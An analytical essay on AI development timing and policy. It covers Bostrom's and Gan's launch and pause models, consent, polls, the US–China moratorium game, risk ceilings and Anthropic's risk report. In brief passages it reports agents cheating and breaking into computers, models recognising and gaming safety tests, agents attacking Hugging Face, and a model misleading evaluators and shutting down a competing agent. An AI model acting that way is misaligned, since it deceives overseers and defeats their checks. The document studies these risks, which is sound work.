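They agree less about restrictions. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. What they lost was mostly economic activity, as it would be if a restriction slowed growth. But delaying AI might also keep cures from patients, which funding safety research does not do. Jones's result strongly supports funding the research, but it supports a restriction only if people would give up mainly income and not years of life.

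### What people alive today care about

Even someone who counts only existing people may object to counting only their years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this point in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit complained that in Bostrom's version of risky surgery, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's wishes.

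Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one to save a grandparent. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive, and that he cares about future generations too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, argued that the choice of ethical view settles the answer before any calculation begins. If only the present generation matters, and only AI can make it immortal, then people should obviously gamble nearly everything on AI. He compared Bostrom's approach to advising someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it.

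Bostrom replied that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to examine the parts one at a time. He had done the same with the impersonal view in earlier papers, and some people, including Häggström, had attacked him for that as well. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took one of Bostrom's claims about future generations literally, and he now says the same of the 2026 paper even more strongly. He also thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first, when the other half might come too late to matter.

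Another participant argued that it is unfair to call the person-affecting view selfish, because many people who hold it devote their lives to helping others. They doubt that creating new happy people does good while existing people are suffering. This answers Habryka's comparison, because someone with a person-affecting view cares about every living person and would not kill one to save another.

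The participants also disagreed about what most people want. Habryka cited rules for storing nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years as evidence that voters care about future generations. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such measures than on amenities for people alive now, and leave large debts to later generations. Another reader added that people are having fewer children and have done little about climate change. But low spending does not refute Habryka's claim, which was only that people are not indifferent to extinction, not that they care about future generations as much as about themselves.

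Even modest concern for the future can justify a delay. In the example at the start of this section, the best time to launch depends on how much someone values humanity's whole future relative to long lives for everyone alive today. If they value the future less than about 0.4 times as much, they should launch now. Between 0.4 and just under 10 times, they should wait ten years, and above that they should wait 50. So a person can care more than twice as much about people alive today as about all future generations combined and still want a ten-year delay.

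Counting only years of life has another odd result. Both Bostrom and Jones treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same danger. Jones notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, which could justify accepting less risk. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. In his terms, that is no worse than a launch that would certainly kill 1.6 billion people and give everyone else very long lives. Few governments would approve a launch that was certain to kill so many, and if risking everyone's death is worse, they should be even less willing to accept the 19% risk.

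### The old, the sick and the poor

Developing advanced AI sooner would benefit the old and the sick most, because they have the least time to wait. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success.

Many philosophers believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that on this view humanity should launch sooner than his main results suggest. People in poor countries have less time to wait. They are younger on average than people in rich countries, but their lives are short enough that they still have fewer years left.

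It is less clear how age should affect priority. Bostrom considers four ways of deciding whose lifespan makes them badly off.

| Who is badly off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years left | The old | Shorter |
| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Longer |
| People whose whole lives will be short | On average, older people in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Shorter in rich countries |
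| People who may die before about 70 | The young | Much longer |

Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. One dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because the child has lived less so far.

He also rejects the fourth answer, that a life is complete at about 70. He thinks people find this plausible because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. Even now, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live, but the patients were not deciding whether to put their grandchildren at risk to live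 longer.

Bostrom's argument also depends on measuring how badly off people would be without AI. If a launch failed and killed everyone, the worst-off people would be small children, who would have had almost no life. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off therefore has a strong reason to wait until failure is unlikely. The same concern for the unfortunate can support either speed or caution, depending on whether we judge who is worst off before the launch or after it.

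In Jones's first model, poor people have a different reason to accept risk, because extra money helps them more. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, an average American would run the AI for four and a half years. Someone who consumes half as much would run it for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR) about this work, suggests that poorer countries may tolerate more risk than the United States.

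However, the model works badly for very poor people. With a γ of 2, it assigns zero value to a year of life for someone who consumes about $5,700 a year, and negative value for anyone who consumes less. Billions of people live on less than that, and they clearly want to go on living. Any benefit to them also depends on whether they would get a share of the wealth and the treatments.

Jones worries that the people making the decisions, the entrepreneurs who build AI, may be much more willing to gamble than the average person, even though everyone would face the same risk.

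### Consent

A doctor who thinks an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody has asked the sick, their families or their compatriots to accept this gamble. They have particular contempt for people who would risk every child on the planet for a small chance of their own immortality.

Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving consent out of his paper. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and an especially bad kind when everyone might die as a result. A reader of Bostrom's paper also noted that many religious and conservative people find the prospect of biological immortality repellent.

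Requiring everyone's consent would let a single person stop the project, which Häggström accepts would amount to a ban. He instead asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. That is much fairer than letting a few companies decide, but if 60% of people agreed to a launch and it killed everyone, the 40% who had refused the risk would die too.

Delay raises a similar problem, since nobody has asked dying patients whether they agree to wait. Yudkowsky answers that a rushed superintelligence would kill them anyway, but this argument works only if the risk is very high. At a risk of 10%, delay would deprive some of them of a real chance of a cure.

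A failed launch kills people because somebody chose to build the machine, whereas nobody gave patients the diseases that kill them during a delay. Most legal systems treat killing a person much more severely than failing to save one. On that principle, the need for consent is greater for developers than for people who ask them to wait. But a government that bans a treatment that would have worked is also responsible for the result, so the difference is one of degree.

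### What the polls show

Polls give a rough idea of whether people would consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from an autumn 2025 survey of about 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy and employs two of the paper's seven authors. The paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure. The 64% includes both people who wanted proof of safety first and people who never wanted superhuman AI.

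Earlier polls had similar results. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and they report that about 60% supported the six-month pause the institute was then asking for.

The 64% figure is good evidence that most Americans did not want companies to build superintelligence before knowing whether it was safe. It does not measure how much risk they would accept. "Safe" could mean a risk of 1% or one in a billion, and people who are asked only about safety may not think about patients who would die during the wait. The figure also does not show whether they were worried about humanity's future or only about their own lives.

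A more useful poll would offer a choice between options that both have serious drawbacks. For example, it could ask whether people would accept a ten-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% if 600 million people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. Pollsters would also have to ask this in many countries. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them agreed to a launch, they would fall far short of the majority Häggström wants.

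## What a delay does to the risk

A ten-year delay may be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, but it might not lower the risk at all. Time makes AI safer only if people use it to work out how to build safe systems. Otherwise the risk can even rise, because existing models can do harm in the meantime.

### Two kinds of danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard from a 2014 book by Bostrom. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. A model that runs for two years has about twice as many chances to escape or do damage as one that runs for a year. Step hazard is the danger of each advance in capability, since nobody knows how a stronger model will behave until someone trains it. It depends on how far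 capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

Slowing down therefore adds state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose AI passes through three levels of capability. Having the models around carries a risk of 0.1% a month at the lowest level, 0.5% at the middle and 2% at the highest, and each of the three advances carries a one-time risk of 5%.

| | Six months at each level | Twelve months at each level | Twelve months, with every danger halved |
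|---|---|---|---|
| Total state hazard | 15.6% | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| Total step hazard | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 26% | 37% | 21% |

(The chance of catastrophe is lower than the sum of the hazards because a catastrophe can happen only once.)

In this example, going half as fast raises the risk from 26% to 37% if nobody learns anything. To keep the risk at 26%, people would have to use the extra 18 months to make the models and the advances about a third less dangerous.

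In Gan's notation, F is the level of capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that level, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress, and t′(F) is the number of months that developers spend on each unit. Without any safety work, the total hazard is

∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed appears only in the first integral. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues unless people also switch off existing models, which few proposals include.

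### Gan's model

Gan models an AI company as it progresses from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project uses both milestones in its forecasts. Capability is 0 at the first milestone and 1 at the second, and the company takes 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed.

At full speed, the company gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

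Capability research speeds up when it gets more computing power and when the models that help with it improve. By the end of the period, the same computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the start. Most of the progress therefore comes late. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three quarters of the total hazard.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard at any moment is

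[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The brackets contain the state hazard and the step hazard at the current speed of progress. Both halve each time S grows by about 0.69.

The company must follow two rules. A risk ceiling limits the combined chance of catastrophe across three companies to 4.8% a month. Under a deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might need only about a year to catch up.

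Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, even if development stopped there. Getting under the ceiling means halving that risk 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17 months. It has 30 months, counting 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes in the main case, no policy can satisfy both rules.

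Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, an AI company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger AI. Then it follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. By that time its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research takes only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety research.

This policy satisfies both rules as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main case. At exactly that productivity it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full speed in the main case. (The comparison is kind to full speed. If safety research really were that unproductive, the risk at full speed would be nearly 90%.)

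| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Main case | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 69% of main case | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | Main case | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with less safety research | Main case | 8% | 4.1% |

The loss is 13% over five years, but it is severe at the start. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so students would lose their AI tutors and hospitals their AI tools, including those that run on today's models. The five-year loss looks small because customers get the strongest models and far more computing power after that. The policy in the last row loses less overall but still gives up about half of the value of the first two years.

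#### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the important inputs (the 75% risk, the 18 months and the one-year deadline) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says they are judgments.

The estimate of how productive safety research is matters most, and it also comes from a judgment. The AI Futures Project thought that a system of outside safety reviews might cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those reviews as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to explain the drop, each month of safety research at the usual 5% of computing power must make all later models 8.3% less dangerous. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give an estimate less than half as high, and no policy could satisfy both rules.

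The model also assumes that lessons from weak AI systems fully apply to strong ones. If half that knowledge became useless as capability rose, learn-then-replay would work only if safety research were more productive than in the main case.

The ceiling alone guarantees very little. Companies that stayed at 4.8% a month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much safer because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling until near the end. A government that wants to keep AI compatible with survival should therefore limit the total risk as well as the monthly hazard.

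#### If safety research achieves nothing

Slowing development usually raises the risk of catastrophe if safety research doesn't work. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches development from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with models 21 months out of date raises the risk by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

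A complete stop at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. This is because early models are fairly safe to have around, and the company returns with more computing power, so it gets through the dangerous levels faster. After about month 13, a stop like this raises the risk.

The result depends on the assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. That is doubtful, because a company that makes a month's progress in a week has less time to notice that something is wrong.

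### When a month of delay buys the most

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He compares doing alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's agents cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study how that happens and try to prevent it.

This is a good reason to think that a month of delay improves safety more now than it did in 2023. But by the same reasoning, a month of delay next year could improve it even more.

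#### Waiting for the real system

Bostrom builds this idea into a staged version of his timing model. Before anyone has a system ready to launch, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with safety research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

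| Stage | Length | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system is ready | Depends on the scenario | Moderate |
| Just after it is ready | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| After that | Several years | Moderate again |
| From then on | No end | Very slow |

In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes right after the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Safety work halves it in three months, halves it again over the next year, and then lowers it by only a twentieth each year. A 15-month pause cuts the risk to 5%. Ten more years would cut it only to 3%, and about 7.5% of the people alive today would die in that time. Someone who counts only the interests of people alive today should launch after about 15 months, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future might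 still wait.

Bostrom even finds that reaching the windfall sooner can be best. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where the system would normally take five years to build, the best choice is to speed up the work and launch after 1.3 years, including the pause.

He also considers adding safety tests. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time. One pass would lower the average to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Researchers test again each time they have made the system another 20% safer. The best launch date therefore depends on the results. People launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing.

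But a system that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test, and GPT-6 Astra can already recognise tests about half the time. If a dangerous system recognised half of its tests and passed all of those, one pass would lower the average only to about 40%.

#### Stopping early

In Gan's model, by contrast, earlier months are usually worth more. The value of a short pause, per month, is

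m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. Early on, nearly all the hazard is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe. Later, there is less danger left to prevent and the current model is much more dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, a month's pause at the start removes about 8% of the total hazard. After month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

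Waiting can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models stop applying. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the computing power that capability research had been using.

| Safety research as models improve | Knowledge that stays useful | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes at the best time |
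|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | Start | 15% | 15% |
| Becomes three times as productive | All | Start | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Becomes three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Pausing too early adds less risk than pausing too late. If the last row is right, a company that pauses at the start instead of in month 9.2 adds three percentage points to the risk. If the first row is right and the company waits until month 9.2, the risk is about 24% instead of 15% by Gan's formula. Someone who doesn't know which row is right should therefore lean towards an early pause.

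Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Gan is about whether people can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory. In Bostrom's models, all the danger comes at launch. In Gan's full-speed scenario, merely having the final model for a month carries about a 45% chance of catastrophe, so nobody could safely spend a year studying it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that danger can begin before launch. A late pause also requires companies to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing.

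### How long would be enough?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than the time needed, he expects an international agreement will be necessary.

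The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a great reduction can still leave a large risk. Suppose the risk is 50% and people will accept 1%. Safety work has to halve the risk about six times. That takes 18 months if each halving takes three months, six years if each takes a year, and 12 years if each takes two. One or two halvings would be a great reduction, but they would leave a risk of 25% or 12.5%.

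Nobody knows how long it takes to halve the risk. The early halvings may be easier than the later ones, as they are in Bostrom's staged model. If so, Lifland's estimate would be the better one for anyone who wants a very low risk.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would let American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

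The measures that companies are discussing would buy much less time. In November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland gives rough estimates of what this and two smaller steps by Anthropic would achieve:

- A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
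- A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout.
- Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

All three fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, though he would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

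Carlsmith supports a multi-year delay in an ideal world but criticises campaigners who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. He bases this on a comparison between the fall in AI risk from each year of delay and two other figures, the 0.75% of people who die each year and a guess of 0.1% for other threats to humanity's survival. By that measure, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much future generations count. He thinks reductions of that size would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

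### How a delay can raise the risk

#### Rivals continue

President Trump opposes slowing down because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the world would still get superintelligence, possibly from developers who had done less to make it safe.

How quickly China would catch up depends on how much its companies rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't build on American work. According to the article, these companies train their models on the output of American ones, buy the same training data later for much less, and find out which methods work before spending money on them.

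If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between them might hardly change. But this would do little to reduce the danger inside the American companies, which could keep using their unreleased models to build stronger ones. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow that work. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

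Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is also optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. These estimates make a unilateral slowdown of several months look feasible, but they don't support one lasting the many years that Lifland wants.

#### Work moves out of sight

A restriction can also change who builds AI. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which carry different dangers.

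| Who stops | How long it could last | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Until a competitor catches up, now a few months at most | Competitors may be less careful |
| One country's companies, by law | Longer | Work moves abroad, underground or into the military |
| Companies everywhere, by treaty | Longest | Some countries cheat or refuse to join, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict |

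He finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. It is also the least useful now, when the leading companies are so close together.

Exempting national security work from a ban could be especially harmful. Researchers would move from civilian companies to military projects, which are more secretive, focus more on weapons, and might be worse at alignment. A treaty that covers military work and allows inspections would avoid this, but Bostrom worries that enforcing it could require a dangerously powerful authority, and that the ban might never end.

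Governments that pause AI development too early could also use up political support. If the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to stop again when it would help more. Gan's formula favours an early pause but leaves out this risk.

#### Progress piles up

Suppose governments stop companies from training stronger models for two years, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If computing power quadruples each year, as in Gan's scenario, and better methods triple what each operation achieves each year, companies could train with 144 times as much effective computing power when the pause ends. Years of progress could then arrive within months, and society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

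An overhang is dangerous only if companies use it to go faster. In learn-then-replay, the company uses the extra computing power for safety research and develops its models no faster than before. A pause should therefore come with a speed limit for the period afterwards. Carlsmith similarly argues that restraint should continue at each new level of capability, because a single pause is unlikely to solve the problem for good.

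Limiting chips and research during the pause would also shrink the overhang, though algorithmic research, as Carlsmith warns, is hard to monitor.

#### Other dangers remain

During a pause, people still face wars and pandemics, which existing AI may make more likely and more advanced AI might have helped prevent. In Bostrom's staged model, if the death rate doubles once the system is ready, the best pause is only modestly shorter, though a much larger rise would shorten it more. Carlsmith adds that the early years of superintelligence may be dangerous too, so launching it would not remove these threats at once.

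### Would every country gain by defecting?

Critics of a moratorium often argue that it can't last because each country would do better by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence.

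The critics have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In an arms race, for example, a country may want more weapons whether or not its enemy builds them.

Carlsmith doubts that superintelligence fits this pattern. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, because your version is a little safer and you would rather win. But if your rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

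Whether a leader should wait when the rival waits depends on how bad it would be to live in a world the rival controls. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country is worth 1, and a shared future is worth the average of 1 and the value of a world led by the rival. Waiting is then the best response to a waiting rival only if a world led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11. A leader who thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction will rush even if the rival waits.

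#### The moratorium game

Roussel and colleagues work this out in more detail. Two states each choose to race or to stop for long enough to make their systems safe. There are three possible outcomes:

- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, and it runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
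- If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A state that stops has no such risk but is less likely to win. Racing helps more when the states know fairly well who is ahead, and less when σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is high.

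Let r be the 15% risk, let q be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice, and let B = r/σ. If the rival stops, a state should stop too when

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races, it should still stop when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

The table gives these thresholds for two evenly matched states.

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Stop if the rival stops | Stop even if the rival races |
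|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, a C of 1.6 means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Below that, both states race and the critics are right. Above 8.9, both stop without any agreement. In between, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes stopping easier.

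Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time if both make the same choice. The leader should stop even if its rival races. Stopping lowers its chance of winning to 81%, but racing would give it no better chance of winning safely and would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 3% to 15%. The rival has little to lose and should keep racing unless C is above 3.9. A large lead therefore makes it easier for one state to stop but harder to get both to stop.

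Roussel and colleagues refute the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but they don't show that it favours stopping now, because that depends on C and W, which nobody can measure. They argue that governments have taken loss of control more seriously since 2023, and cite the safety institutes that several countries have set up. Trump's remark is evidence against this, since it suggests that he sees a very large prize and a fairly small danger.

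The model also favors stopping, because it leaves out the patients who would die during a moratorium and assumes that a state that stops can then build superintelligence with no risk. If stopping only cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the threshold of 1.6 in the first row would rise to about 2.

A government also has to judge whether its rival has stopped. With the numbers in the first row and a C of 2, it should stop only if it is at least 79% sure that the rival has. If C is 4, it needs to be only 31% sure. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, and they can be less thorough when both governments believe that a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race.

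## How a restriction would end

Inspectors who count chips can tell a government whether its rival has stopped, but not when development would be safe to resume. A survival condition lets developers go ahead once the risk is low enough, so somebody has to decide what evidence counts and then judge it. A halt doesn't require that judgment, because nobody has to approve anything.

### Why approval is harder to organise than a stop

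Carlsmith thinks a government could stop ("red-light") or approve ("green-light") AI projects within its own country in a fairly ordinary way. A company that wanted to build a stronger model would submit a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the project is safe enough. A neutral regulator would review it confidentially and approve or reject the project. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and the manufacturers still compete. Carlsmith wants AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and wants it to be illegal to proceed without approval.

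Rival states have no neutral regulator. If the United States asked an international body to approve a new training method, the body's experts would have to study it, and some of them would be Chinese or might be working secretly for China. American officials would assume that the method would leak immediately. If it did, any secret project in China or elsewhere could use it, and the restriction would become harder to maintain. A ban on large training projects needs much less trust, because inspectors can look for data centres without learning how anyone's algorithms work.

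The ways around this all have drawbacks. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage and be worse off if the agreement broke down. One powerful country could impose the rules on everyone else, which would avoid sharing secrets but concentrate power. Carlsmith also suggests that AI tools might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents, or that governments might find evaluators whom both sides trust, but neither arrangement exists yet.

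Agreeing on a stop first and leaving approval for later could be worthwhile if the danger is extreme. But Carlsmith warns that questions about approval might soon become urgent if the stop does not hold for long.

### The tests on offer

#### Scientific agreement and public support

Neither condition in the October 2025 statement requires anyone to calculate a probability, and a company cannot meet either one by hiring its own assessors.

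Both conditions are a long way off. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, at least 38% of AI researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If broad agreement means that nine in ten researchers put the risk below 1%, many of them would have to change their minds. Even then, the public might not agree. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the American scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37% of American adults did.

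#### A ceiling on risk

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

A company that ran exactly this risk would have a 0.99^12, or 88.6%, chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, so its yearly risk would be about 11%. The combined risk from three such companies would be about 30% a year, and the risk from just one would be 45% over five years.

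Regulators of other dangerous technologies are far stricter. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which developed its limits partly for nuclear power stations, considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same figure as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

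| Standard | Event | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example, one company | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 9 |
| British limit for the public | Death of a particular person | 1 in 10,000 |
| US benchmark for nuclear power | Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aviation standard | One type of catastrophic failure on an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year | About 1 in 330,000 |

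The cap is more than 1,000 times as loose as the nuclear benchmark, even though an AI catastrophe might kill everyone and a damaged reactor core may kill nobody. It would be far too loose as a permanent standard for human survival.

Accepting a 1% risk per company makes more sense as an emergency measure, since it is a big improvement on Gan's full-speed scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, or more than 7% a month. Superintelligence might also offer people much more than a nuclear reactor does, so there is a case for accepting more risk from AI, though hardly a thousand times more every year.

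The same cap could also restrict nothing. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within a year at 4%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a month for the whole industry. An assessor who agreed with him would have let every company carry on, even though Christiano thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not if companies build as fast as they can.

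The assessors would have to rely on judgment, because a safe record cannot prove much. To show with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below 1%, they would need about 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident from the well-measured failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on misaligned AI. Breakthrough Journal rightly calls for scrutiny of the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophe. A legal limit would make that scrutiny more important, since a company's next model could depend on whether an assessor estimated the risk at 0.9% or 1.1%.

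#### Checkpoints and waiting periods

Amodei's plan relies on checkpoints, where a company has to meet safety thresholds, and on the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, rather than on a single number. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and much depends on where the thresholds are set.

A waiting period gives evaluators time to find problems but delays a company only briefly, whatever they find, while a checkpoint can stop a company for as long as its evidence falls short. The waiting period would become a kind of checkpoint too if a government agency could extend it whenever evaluators found something alarming, as Amodei suggests.

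### Could today's evidence pass?

The risk report that Anthropic publishes every few months is probably the closest thing to a safety case for a frontier model. The August 2026 edition covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In controlled tests, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down an AI agent that was competing with it.

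Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches its rating through a chain of claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that remains possible.

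The third claim is the hardest to establish because it concerns something nobody has seen. Anthropic supports it with its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment test results.

#### METR's review

In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

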